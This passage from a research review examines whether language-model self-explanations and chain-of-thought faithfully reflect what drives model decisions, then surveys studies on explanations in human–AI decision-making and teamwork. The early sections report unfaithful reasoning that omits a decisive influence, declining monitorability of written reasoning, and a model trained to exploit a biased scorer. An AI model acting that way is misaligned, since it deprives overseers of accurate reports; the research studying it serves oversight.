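But an explanation can help prediction simply because it is sensible. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped prediction more in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage is consistent but small. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, so explanations from a model with no access to their inner workings still provided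 roughly nine-tenths of the gain.

In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. One such case was a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers exchanged the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The second choice showed that something other than the stated principle had decided the first, even though the principle was consistent with it.

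These averages come from questions with two possible answers, where the models had no obvious incentive to hide anything. The predictors were also language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test with both people and language models as predictors, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

### Concepts the model could put into words

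None of these tests looks inside the model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a tool they call the Jacobian lens to search the activations of Anthropic's Claude models for concepts that a model is ready to express, whether or not it does.

The lens uses gradients. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in that layer's activations would change the network's final activations, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. If h is the layer's activations and W is the matrix that turns final activations into scores for words, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

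word scores = W J h

The highest-scoring words are those that the activations generally make the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one text. Each word also has its own direction in the activations, so researchers can replace one concept with another.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model named rugby instead. In another test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that depended on an unstated step like this, such swaps produced the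 intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

These word directions capture only about 6% to 7% of the variation in how a model represents a concept. Yet swapping just this part of the activations for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. The model's reports therefore depend mainly on a small part of what it represents, and it also uses that part for some of its silent reasoning.

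Other behaviour does not use this part. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked, the model named the language as "French" and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a similar experiment, the researchers changed the number in the model's activations that represented how many characters a line contained. This changed the count the model stated when asked, but not where it broke the line when it was simply writing.

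Gurnee and colleagues show that a model's self-reports can depend on internal states that also guide its reasoning, so they are not necessarily made up. They also show that a model can use information without drawing on the representation it would use to report it. For example, an agent asked why it broke a line at a certain point could give the correct character count even though it had not used the representation behind that report to make the decision. Most of the reports they tested were single words, much simpler than an explanation of why an agent chose one courier over another.

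The lens could also reveal something that a self-report leaves out. In a model trained to get high scores from a biased scoring system, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". But a word's appearance does not establish that the concept affected the model's action. "Spanish", for example, appeared even during tasks that did not depend on it. Researchers have to change the activation to test whether it mattered. The lens is also approximate and, in its basic form, finds only concepts that a single token can express, so a concept may be present even if the lens does not show it. The describing adapters discussed earlier report what fine-tuning changed, rather than why the model took a particular action.

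### Tasks that need written reasoning

A chain of thought is most trustworthy when the model can't do the task without one. If the model has to write down the result of each step to reach the next, the steps are part of how it gets the answer. But it can use a hint without writing any steps, so the hint test examines written reasoning where it is easiest to leave something out.

*CASE* (2026) describes several ways to measure how much a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. One is to ask for the answer after only part of the reasoning. If the model already gives its final answer, it did not need the rest. Another is to keep the reasoning fixed and change the question. If the answer changes to fit the new question, the model is getting at least part of it without going through the reasoning. Young cites earlier work on Claude models in which the effect of altering the reasoning varied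 greatly from task to task, so a result for arithmetic is weak evidence about courier bookings.

Gurnee and colleagues found supporting evidence inside the network. When they removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, across a range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on school mathematics problems if it had to answer directly, but its performance fell much less if it could write out its steps. They interpret this to mean that the written steps held intermediate results the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

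Young describes a method in which the model translates a question into a computer program, and running the program gives the answer. The program is therefore guaranteed to be a faithful account of how the answer was produced, though not of why the model wrote that program. The method works only for questions that can be expressed as code.

Which tasks need written reasoning depends on the model. Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, while the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 becoming prominent in successive layers. Davies and Bearman report that leading models can increasingly reason without a chain of thought, or rely on it less. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, Davies and Bearman report that unfaithful reasoning is becoming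 less common in Anthropic's more powerful models, though the company's own evaluations still find it. They also found that no leading developer publishes results for a full set of faithfulness tests, and that developers who report on faithfulness measure it differently.

Almost all of this evidence comes from single questions with a few fixed answers. An agent may take dozens of actions, and something it read at the start may influence a choice much later. The dispatcher can still run a simple version of the hint test on her own agent by repeating the booking several times with the badge on B's listing and several times without it. She needs several runs of each because *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that a model's answers and explanations can vary from run to run. If the agent books B far less often without the badge, the badge influenced its choice, whatever reasons it wrote.

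## Whether explanations improve decisions made with AI advice

An AI adviser makes a recommendation and leaves the decision to a person, unlike an agent that acts alongside people in real time. Designers often add an explanation, hoping it will help the person tell good advice from bad. Even a faithful explanation can fail to do this, so researchers have to measure whether it improves people's decisions.

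Suppose a firm divides its dispatchers at random into three groups and asks them all to predict which parcels will arrive on time:

| Group | What the dispatchers see | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The parcel's details | 70% |
| Advice only | The details and the AI's forecast | 77% |
| Advice with explanation | The details, the forecast and the reasons for it | 78% |

The group that saw the forecast with an explanation did 8 points better than the group that saw neither. The group that saw only the forecast did 7 points better, so the explanation itself added 1 point. Without an advice-only group, a study could find a large benefit from "explainable AI" even if nobody read the explanations.

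### How much an explanation adds

Experiments use different tasks and scales, so researchers who want to combine them first convert each result to a standardised mean difference:

SMD = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary within the groups. If it is 10 points for the dispatchers, the 8-point difference is an SMD of 0.8 and the 1-point difference is an SMD of 0.1. An SMD of 0.1 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, it means a randomly chosen person from the better group outscores a randomly chosen person from the other group only about 53% of the time. The studies below use Hedges' g, a version of the SMD corrected for small samples.

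*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies in which people made decisions that could be scored as right or wrong. It compares people who received AI advice with explanations to unaided people (about 4,600 participants) and to people who received only the advice (about 7,700).

| Advice with explanation, compared with | SMD | 95% interval |
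|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice only, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Advice only, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Advice only, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, advice and explanation together would raise it by about 5 points over no help, but the explanation would contribute less than 1 point.

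Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers did not say how they had assigned people to groups or dropped participants afterward. The studies at high risk reported an average gain of 0.28 from explanations, more than five times the gain in the low-risk studies, which was not statistically significant. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, though explanations may still have some effect, since the interval allows an SMD of 0.14.

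The average effect of explanations can hide large benefits in some settings and harm in others. Haag found some such variation, but most of it came from five unusual results. Excluding them barely changed the average, which became 0.10, but reduced the share of variation that chance could not explain from 50% to 15%.

The analysis covers only accuracy during the task. Haag excluded experiments that showed explanations afterward to teach participants, and did not measure whether explanations saved time. Some of the advice-only groups also saw how confident the AI was, which makes them harder to improve on than groups that saw only a recommendation.

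The gain from adding an explanation to AI advice did not differ significantly by type of explanation (p = 0.49). Compared with advice alone, the average gain was 0.11 for explanations that show which inputs mattered, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the first gain was statistically significant by itself.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues reached a more favourable view of counterfactuals in an experiment with 286 people. They compared giving no explanation with giving one of six kinds: the importance of each input, probability scores, decision trees, counterfactuals, explanations in ordinary language, and similar cases. They emphasise the benefits of counterfactuals and the shortcomings of confidence scores as explanations. However, the study was partly meant to develop a questionnaire that measures how explainable people find a system, not how often they decide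 correctly. A confidence score gives no reasons, so it may rate poorly as an explanation and still help someone decide when to doubt the AI. The combined studies also show no advantage for counterfactuals, so this one experiment is weak grounds for preferring them.

### Synergy and outcome feedback

A firm that could let the AI decide by itself also needs to know whether its staff and the AI together do better than either would alone, which is called synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues examined this in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone, but 0.23 below the better of the people or the AI alone (interval 0.07 to 0.39 below).

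Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence significantly changed this result. The analysis is a less direct test of explanations than Haag's because it partly compares experiments that used different tasks. But both analyses give little reason to expect a large benefit from adding an explanation to an ordinary advice system.

Synergy depended most on whether the people or the AI did better alone. It averaged +0.46 where people were better and −0.54 where the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

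That judgment is something people might learn, but few of the experiments gave them a chance to. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. A typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten of the 74 gave any participants outcome feedback, which means telling them the correct answer after each case. Berger and colleagues then recalculated synergy with and without feedback:

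| Conditions | Results | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues estimate the difference between the last two rows at 0.60, with a 97% probability that it is above zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. They conclude that explanations improve synergy mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. For example, suppose an AI predicts that a parcel will be late and gives traffic as the reason. If the dispatcher learns from feedback that the parcel arrived on time, she can start to doubt forecasts that mention traffic.

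The evidence for this is still thin. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and the 24 results behind it come from at most ten papers. None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so the comparison is correlational. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen easier tasks, or tasks on which people were better than the AI, and either choice alone could have raised synergy. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding to their analysis each factor that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered. The result kept the same direction in all 12 models, but unrecorded differences between the studies could still explain it.

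The +0.30 is also not the effect of adding explanations. It compares the team with the better of the person and the AI, so it could be positive even if the explanations contributed nothing. To isolate their contribution, an experiment would assign people at random to four groups and calculate

(both − feedback only) − (explanations only − neither)

Each term is a group's average accuracy. The first bracket is the effect of explanations when people get feedback, and the second is the effect when they don't. If Berger and colleagues are right, the result should be positive.

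In three studies that recorded every decision, participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided the task gave them useful signals. Most studies report only an average over all cases, including early decisions made before participants could have learned much, so the reanalysis may understate the benefit of feedback. In practice, feedback may be late or incomplete. A bank finds out only years later whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

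### Agreement with wrong advice

One reason explanations may add so little is that they persuade people to follow the AI whether or not it is right. The effect on accuracy then depends on which of the two is more accurate. Return to the dispatcher who gets 70 of 100 parcels right alone, with an AI that gets 80. Only the AI is right about 24 of them, and only she is right about 14. If an explanation makes her 10 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's answer in both groups of parcels, she corrects 2.4 more mistakes and makes 1.4 new ones, a net gain of 1 parcel. In general,

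change in accuracy = increase in acceptance × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

This holds if acceptance rises equally for good and bad advice. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, she would gain nothing, and with one that is right 50% of the time, she would lose 2 parcels in 100. An explanation can therefore improve a team's accuracy without helping anyone recognise an error, as long as the AI is more accurate than the person.

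In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that earlier successes with explanations came from experiments in which the AI alone was more accurate than people, with or without its help. In one, people judging whether reviews were deceptive were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. To find out whether explanations do more than make people agree with the AI, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

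The experiments involved 1,626 people and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or a telling phrase. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

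People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly increase this advantage. On beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Highlights chosen by a human expert did not significantly improve accuracy over automatic ones, so poor explanation quality is probably not the only reason explanations didn't help more.

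On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. With an AI about as accurate as the participants, the two effects roughly cancelled in the averages, as the formula predicts.

With book reviews, by contrast, people did about 5% better when the AI was wrong if they saw an explanation rather than the AI's confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because most of the AI's errors were on reviews that most people found easy. After seeing a few obvious mistakes, participants may have learned to be wary.

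Bansal and colleagues also tried to make explanations less persuasive when the AI's confidence was low, by highlighting evidence for the opposite answer too. These adaptive explanations led people to agree with the AI less often in those cases, but overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting the AI's answer helps only if the person can find a better one. Participants still liked some of these displays. On beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful when it came with adaptive explanations from an expert, compared with 57% when it came with confidence alone.

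These experiments also challenge Berger and colleagues' view. Participants learned the correct answer after every case, and synergy was positive, but it was about as high without explanations. Feedback may be necessary for explanations to help, but it was not enough here.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, ran a harsher test, using an AI that was often wrong. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Their model was right 98% of the time, so they altered some of its inputs until it judged only half of the cars in the experiment correctly. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's and could then change their own, but received no feedback. Of these participants, 102 also saw how each feature of the car had affected the AI's answer.

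On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one about once, so they would have done better to ignore the AI. Matschak and colleagues used a survey taken after the task to look for the reasons. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong answers. When the analysis controlled for these attitudes, transparency was associated with fewer such switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage scrutiny but also encourage people to leave the work to the AI.

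This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations but not the attitudes. Someone who had followed the AI several times might have called it competent afterward to justify doing so. The direct link between receiving an explanation and switching to a wrong answer was weak, with a correlation of 0.105. In a sample of 200, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large about 14% of the time. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that people follow bad advice than that explanations cause them to.

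### The cost of checking

Accepting advice without checking it can be reasonable, because checking takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) applies a cost-benefit argument from behavioural economics to this choice. Someone who receives advice can accept it, ignore it and do the task alone, or check it, perhaps with the help of an explanation. People weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain.

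Suppose the AI's forecasts are wrong 20% of the time and each undetected error wastes five minutes of the dispatcher's time. A check that catches every error saves her an average of one minute per parcel, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than that. If she needs three minutes to work out the forecast herself, and the explanation doesn't shorten that, she should accept the advice without checking it. An explanation that cuts the check to ten seconds would make checking worthwhile.

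An explanation such as "The northern depot is closed today" could help a user check a forecast because she can look up whether the depot is open, whereas "Distance contributed 40% to this forecast" gives her nothing to look up. Many experiments may have found no reduction in over-reliance because their explanations didn't make the advice any easier to check.

Fok and Weld judge an explanation by whether it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. Even the message about the depot lets the dispatcher verify only a reason for the forecast, because she can't verify that the parcel will be late until the delivery is due.

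Bansal and colleagues' results fit this argument. A person checking a highlighted phrase in a review has to read the rest of the review, which is the original task. Checking an argument for one answer to a logic question takes much the same reasoning as solving the question. Haag's small average effect also fits, but it doesn't test the theory, because Haag did not sort the studies by how much their explanations reduced the effort of checking.

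A better test needs explanations that people can check quickly, and concept explanations come close to this. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) used networks that work in two stages. The first stage turns an image into scores for concepts that people can name, and the second calculates the answer from those scores. In blackjack, a card game in which players try to get close to 21 without going over, the concepts include the total of the player's cards. If the network reads a hand of 17 as 15, a player can quickly see the error. Some participants could also correct a concept with a slider and see the recommendation change.

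In the blackjack experiment, 104 people each played one game without the AI and 14 with it. Half had an accurate model, which chose the best move 98.9% of the time in tests, and half had one that did so 81.3% of the time. The table shows how often people made the best move according to a standard strategy guide. (Without any AI, the figure was 74.4%.)

| Model | Advice only | Advice with concepts |
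|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Inaccurate | 78.1% | 81.4% |

Concepts improved accuracy in both cases, with p = 0.042 on a one-sided test for improvement. A two-sided test, which also covers harm, would give p of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Furby and colleagues summarise the results as showing no significant gain in accuracy.

The experiment is better evidence that concept explanations increase agreement with the AI than that they help people catch its mistakes. The gain from concepts was about twice as large with the accurate model as with the inaccurate one. If concepts had helped by exposing errors, the gain should have been larger with the inaccurate model, which made more of them. Concepts also made people agree with the AI more often, and agreeing more with a model that is nearly always right improves accuracy without any checking. Even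 the best of these groups did worse than the accurate model would have done alone.

The sliders did not significantly improve accuracy, and only 23 of the 52 players who had them used them. In several groups, players' corrections made the concept scores more accurate but not the model's recommendation. The model's second stage seems to weigh the concepts differently than people do, so people who correct the scores may be disappointed by the resulting recommendation.

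Furby and colleagues also asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten images each. The model diagnosed 70% of the images correctly, and the experts, with its help, diagnosed 78.3% correctly. All the experts saw concept explanations and none worked without the model, so we can't tell how much the model or its explanations contributed.

When experts moved a slider, their diagnosis matched the model's original one 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% when they didn't. Furby and colleagues argue that the sliders helped experts calibrate their trust, because 65.6% is closer to the model's accuracy. But experts may have used the sliders mainly on images where they already doubted the model. They could also agree with the model as often as it is right, but still agree on images it got wrong. Accuracy was almost the same with slider use (78.6%) and without it (78.0%).

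### Where people look

An explanation may also change which facts a person considers. This can improve their decisions, or harm them if the explanation draws attention to the wrong facts. Berger and colleagues cite research on human judgment which found that people decide better when they concentrate on a few relevant facts and know how to use them. Haag describes an investment experiment by Bauer and colleagues (2023) in which explanations changed how much weight people gave to each piece of information, and their decisions sometimes got worse.

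Bansal and colleagues give an example of how this could happen. A review opens with praise and ends with criticism, and the AI wrongly classifies it as positive. If the display highlights only the opening, a hurried reader may stop there. Highlighting the criticism as well should prevent that, and in a pilot study it seemed to make people less likely to follow wrong advice. But people who saw both highlights were less accurate when the AI was right, and in the main experiments the two displays led to similar accuracy overall.

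In the dermatology study, experts who also saw saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for those who did not. With only 12 experts, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.09). The maps may have directed the experts to the right part of the image, but accuracy alone cannot show that. Matschak and colleagues recommend that future experiments use eye-tracking, which could distinguish a change in attention from a general increase in trust.

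Haag offers a related reason why no type of explanation does better than the others. According to cognitive fit theory, people perform better when the form of information suits the task. A counterfactual may suit someone exploring how a system behaves but slow down someone who has to classify hundreds of comments. If so, the best explanation depends on the task, and averages over many tasks would show little difference between types. The theory is hard to test with existing studies because many compare types of explanation without considering how well each fits the task.

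### Limiting the choices instead

All these approaches leave people to decide when to trust the AI, but a system can be designed so that they don't have to. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested a system in which an AI removed the actions it rated as poor and people chose from the rest. The same idea had already worked for classification, where the system offers a short list of possible answers instead of one.

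They tested it with a game about a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, and at each step the player puts out the fire on one burning tile while the other fires may spread. The AI gives every burning tile a Q-value, and the system rescales these so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. It then allows the actions that satisfy

score ≥ 1 − ε

The designers choose ε, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose four tiles are burning and their Q-values are −20, −21, −24 and −40. The rescaled scores are 1, 0.95, 0.8 and 0. With ε = 0.1, the player may choose either of the first two tiles, and with ε = 0.25, any of the first three. With ε = 0, the AI in effect makes the decision, and with ε = 1, the player has a free choice. (The real system also adds a small random bonus to every action except the best, so that results change smoothly with ε and a search for the best setting takes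 fewer games.)

In the experiment, 1,600 participants each played ten games with various values of ε. At the best setting, around 0.1, they scored 29.65% better than people with a free choice and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The AI was far better than unaided people. Vaccaro and colleagues found the largest losses from combining people and AI in such cases, but here the combination produced a small synergy. Players couldn't make the moves the AI rated worst, but they could still improve on its first choice when several moves were nearly as good.

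The 2.31% gain may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best of many settings using the same games they used to measure it. But several settings did better than the AI alone, and the difference was statistically significant for games with ε between 0.08 and 0.12 (p = 0.01). The game is simple, and a firm with a different task would have to find its own best setting by trying many values with real users. The researchers didn't include a group that saw explanations, so the experiment does not show that narrowing the choices works better than explaining them.

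Unlike explanations, the method also prevents a person from overruling the AI by choosing an action it has removed. If the delivery robot's figure for accident risk is out of date, a narrow setting could remove the short route when the dispatcher knows it has become safe. She would need a way to restore the route, which would again require her to judge when the AI is wrong.

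## Whether explanations improve teamwork with an AI agent

When a person and an AI agent work at the same time, an explanation helps only if it saves more time through better coordination than it takes to read. For example, a person loading a van while a robot brings her boxes has less chance to stop and read an explanation than someone getting advice about a parcel, because the robot keeps moving while she reads.

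### Shared mental models and situation awareness

Members of a good team have a shared mental model, meaning they have the same expectations about who will do which job and in what order, and what will happen if the plan changes. When the teammate is an AI agent, the person needs a mental model of its policy, and some agents also estimate what the person is doing.

Situation awareness is a person's picture of what is happening at a particular moment. Researchers distinguish three levels:

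| Level | What the person knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | What is happening now | The robot is at shelf 3 and holds two boxes |
| 2. Comprehension | Why the agent is doing it | It fetches heavy boxes first while the van is empty |
| 3. Projection | What the agent will do next | It will bring the fragile boxes last, so she should leave space on top |

A common test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter stops a simulation at a random point, blanks the screen and asks the participant factual questions, such as what the robot will do next or what would have to change for it to do something else. The answers are right or wrong, so the test doesn't depend on how well people think they understand the robot. But the interruptions disrupt the work, so it is hard to measure awareness and performance in the same session. After the task,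 participants fill in questionnaires about trust, workload and how smoothly they and the robot worked together.

### Building a house in Minecraft

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) measured awareness and performance in two separate experiments, both in the video game Minecraft. A person and a robot build a house from 89 objects. Only the person can place them, while the robot gathers materials, makes some of the parts and leaves them in a shared chest. The two can't chat, but the person can see the game from the robot's point of view.

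The researchers wrote the robot's policy by hand as small decision trees. One tree infers what the person is doing, and another uses that inference to choose the robot's next job. They compared three conditions: no explanation, a short status message giving the trees' current output, and the trees themselves with the active branch highlighted. Both explanations came directly from the policy, so if either failed to help, it wasn't because it misrepresented how the robot made its decisions.

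In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display and answered SAGAT questions every two minutes. Neither explanation significantly improved perception, probably because people could already see both players' views. Both improved comprehension, but only the trees improved people's ability to predict the robot.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience. Each built the house alone, then three times with the robot, once with each display. The participants believed they were working with three different robots. Their solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers analysed the 13 slower builders ("novices") separately from the 17 faster ones ("experts").

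Novices finished significantly faster with the status message than with the trees or no explanation. The trees didn't help them significantly compared with no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. Experts who saw only the robot's choice of job were faster than those who also saw its inference about what they were doing.

So the display that did most for awareness when people were only watching did not speed up either group when they had to build. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already guess what a cooperative robot would do, so paying attention to the explanation cost them more than it gained. Some invented figures show how this could produce the whole pattern. Suppose a builder looks at the display 20 times, for one second each time if it shows a message and three seconds if it shows a tree:

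| Builder and display | Seconds saved by coordination | Seconds spent reading | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, message | 50 | 20 | +30 |
| Novice, tree | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Expert, message | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Expert, tree | 15 | 60 | −45 |

The real experiment did not measure reading time. Participants rated their workload after each build, but the researchers did not report a significant difference in workload. They also split the participants into groups after seeing the building times, and the result for experts only just reached significance (p ≈ 0.04). The attention account is plausible, but another experiment would have to confirm it.

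Participants rated the robot that showed its trees as more intelligent, closer to them and a better teammate than the one that explained nothing. Novices and experts gave similar ratings, even though the explanations had slowed the experts down.

### Score and preference in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi gives a clearer example of people preferring a partner that does not improve their results. Players cooperate to lay cards in order, but each sees only the other's hand. They have a limited supply of hints, and each hint points out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Because hints are scarce, experienced players read extra meaning into each one, which works only if both partners use the same conventions.

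In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 adults play three games of Hanabi with each of two AI partners. SmartBot follows rules that a person wrote. Other-Play was trained with a reinforcement learning method designed to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Participants didn't know which partner was which.

Scores did not differ significantly between the two partners (p = 0.71). But in direct comparisons, participants favoured SmartBot on every question except mental workload. They trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better player. One participant scored 70 points over three games with the learned partner and 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference.

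Experienced players rated the learned partner much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. The learned partner's conventions may partly explain this. Some agents trained this way use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card, a convention that a person could discover only after long observation. Some participants had become frustrated and given up trying to cooperate, so low workload was not always a good sign.

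Siu and colleagues did not test explanations. One sentence explaining the fifth-card convention might have made such hints useful, but that is a guess. Even when preferences don't match scores, they matter to anyone who wants people to use an agent, because experts are often the first to try a new system at work and may abandon a partner they can't understand.

### Editing a partner's decision tree

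Understanding an AI partner has limited value if the partner doesn't adapt. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soups. In one kitchen, a person tried to pass ingredients across a central counter to save walking. The AI partner, which other researchers had trained, stood still for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored 0. When the person instead fetched everything separately, as the AI did, the team scored 40.

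Paleja and colleagues therefore built AI partners whose policies people could read and edit. Each policy is a decision tree trained with reinforcement learning. Its questions are about things a player can name, such as whether a pot is full, and each branch ends in probabilities for actions such as "get an onion". Between rounds, people could add or remove questions and change the actions or their probabilities.

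These probabilities are learned parameters, but unlike most weights in a network, each has an effect that a person can state. Each probability's value to the team still depends on what the person does. Suppose the partner passes a tomato with probability p on each turn. If the person waits at the counter, the team earns 10 points when a tomato arrives and nothing when it doesn't, so waiting earns 10p points on average. If she fetches her own, the team always earns 6 points.

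| Value of p | Waiting at the counter | Fetching her own | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 6 | Fetch |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | Fetch |
| 0.8 | 8 | 6 | Wait |

Raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 gains nothing, and raising it to 0.8 gains 2 points a turn only if the human teammate knows about the change and starts waiting. A teammate who edits the tree herself knows about the change and can see in the next round whether it had the effect she wanted.

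The experiment divided 50 people equally among five kinds of partner:

| Partner | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|
| Editable tree | The person could change the tree and see the result |
| Self-adjusting tree | The system spent five minutes training the tree on the person's play, then showed it |
| Visible tree | The person could look at the tree, which never changed |
| Hidden tree | The person saw nothing, though the partner used the same tree |
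| Opaque network | The person saw nothing |

Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one, a barrier forced the cooks to pass items to each other. In the other, they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients earned more and were easier to make by sharing.

The partner followed the same policy whether its tree was visible or hidden, so comparing these two conditions is the clearest test of the effect of reading alone. Seeing the tree did not significantly improve the score. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than those who could only look at it and those who could not see it. Teams with an editable or self-adjusting tree also improved significantly over the four rounds in that kitchen, and the other teams did not.

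The opaque network was the strongest partner overall. In the kitchen with the barrier, it did significantly better than all four kinds of tree. In the other kitchen, it outperformed every kind except the editable tree, and the difference between those two was not significant.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of opacity, because the network also performed better to begin with. With the simulated partners used in training, it averaged 403 points in the barrier kitchen and 295 in the other, while the trees averaged 315 and 171. After the researchers removed redundant branches, the trained trees had only two or three leaves, so people who edited them started with a weak partner. A better method of training readable policies might reduce or eliminate the network's advantage.

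In the barrier kitchen, the average score of teams with an editable tree fell after the first round and rose again only later. Paleja and colleagues compare this drop to what happens in human teams, which often do worse while they work out their roles. By the third and fourth rounds, several teams with an editable tree had beaten the best score anyone achieved with the network. Four rounds are too few to show whether the improvement would have continued.

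The editor received an average usability score of 58, with some participants rating it good and others poor. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who were more familiar with decision trees improved more. Familiarity with trees may help people understand an explanation faster, whereas skill at the game may make them need it less. The expert builders in Minecraft were experts only at the game.

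Participants' ratings mostly followed performance. In the optional kitchen, they found teamwork more fluent with the editable tree than with the hidden tree or the self-adjusting one. Their ratings of the editable tree and the network did not differ significantly. No team came close to the 408 points that two simple programs earned in that kitchen by following a fixed plan for sharing ingredients. Two programs that worked separately earned 306.

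Time spent reading and editing between rounds did not count against the score. A firm that pays for that time would gain less from editing at first, though a single edit could improve every later round.

### Explanations during play

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested short explanations given to people while they played Overcooked. The agent's "manager" network chooses one of 12 subtasks, and its "worker" network carries it out. Each explanation states the chosen subtask, for example "I want to put onion in pot", but not why the manager chose it.

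The manager can choose a new subtask at every time step, and in pilot studies a message for every choice overwhelmed people. Fernandes and Sardinha therefore sent messages only when they might help the two coordinate:

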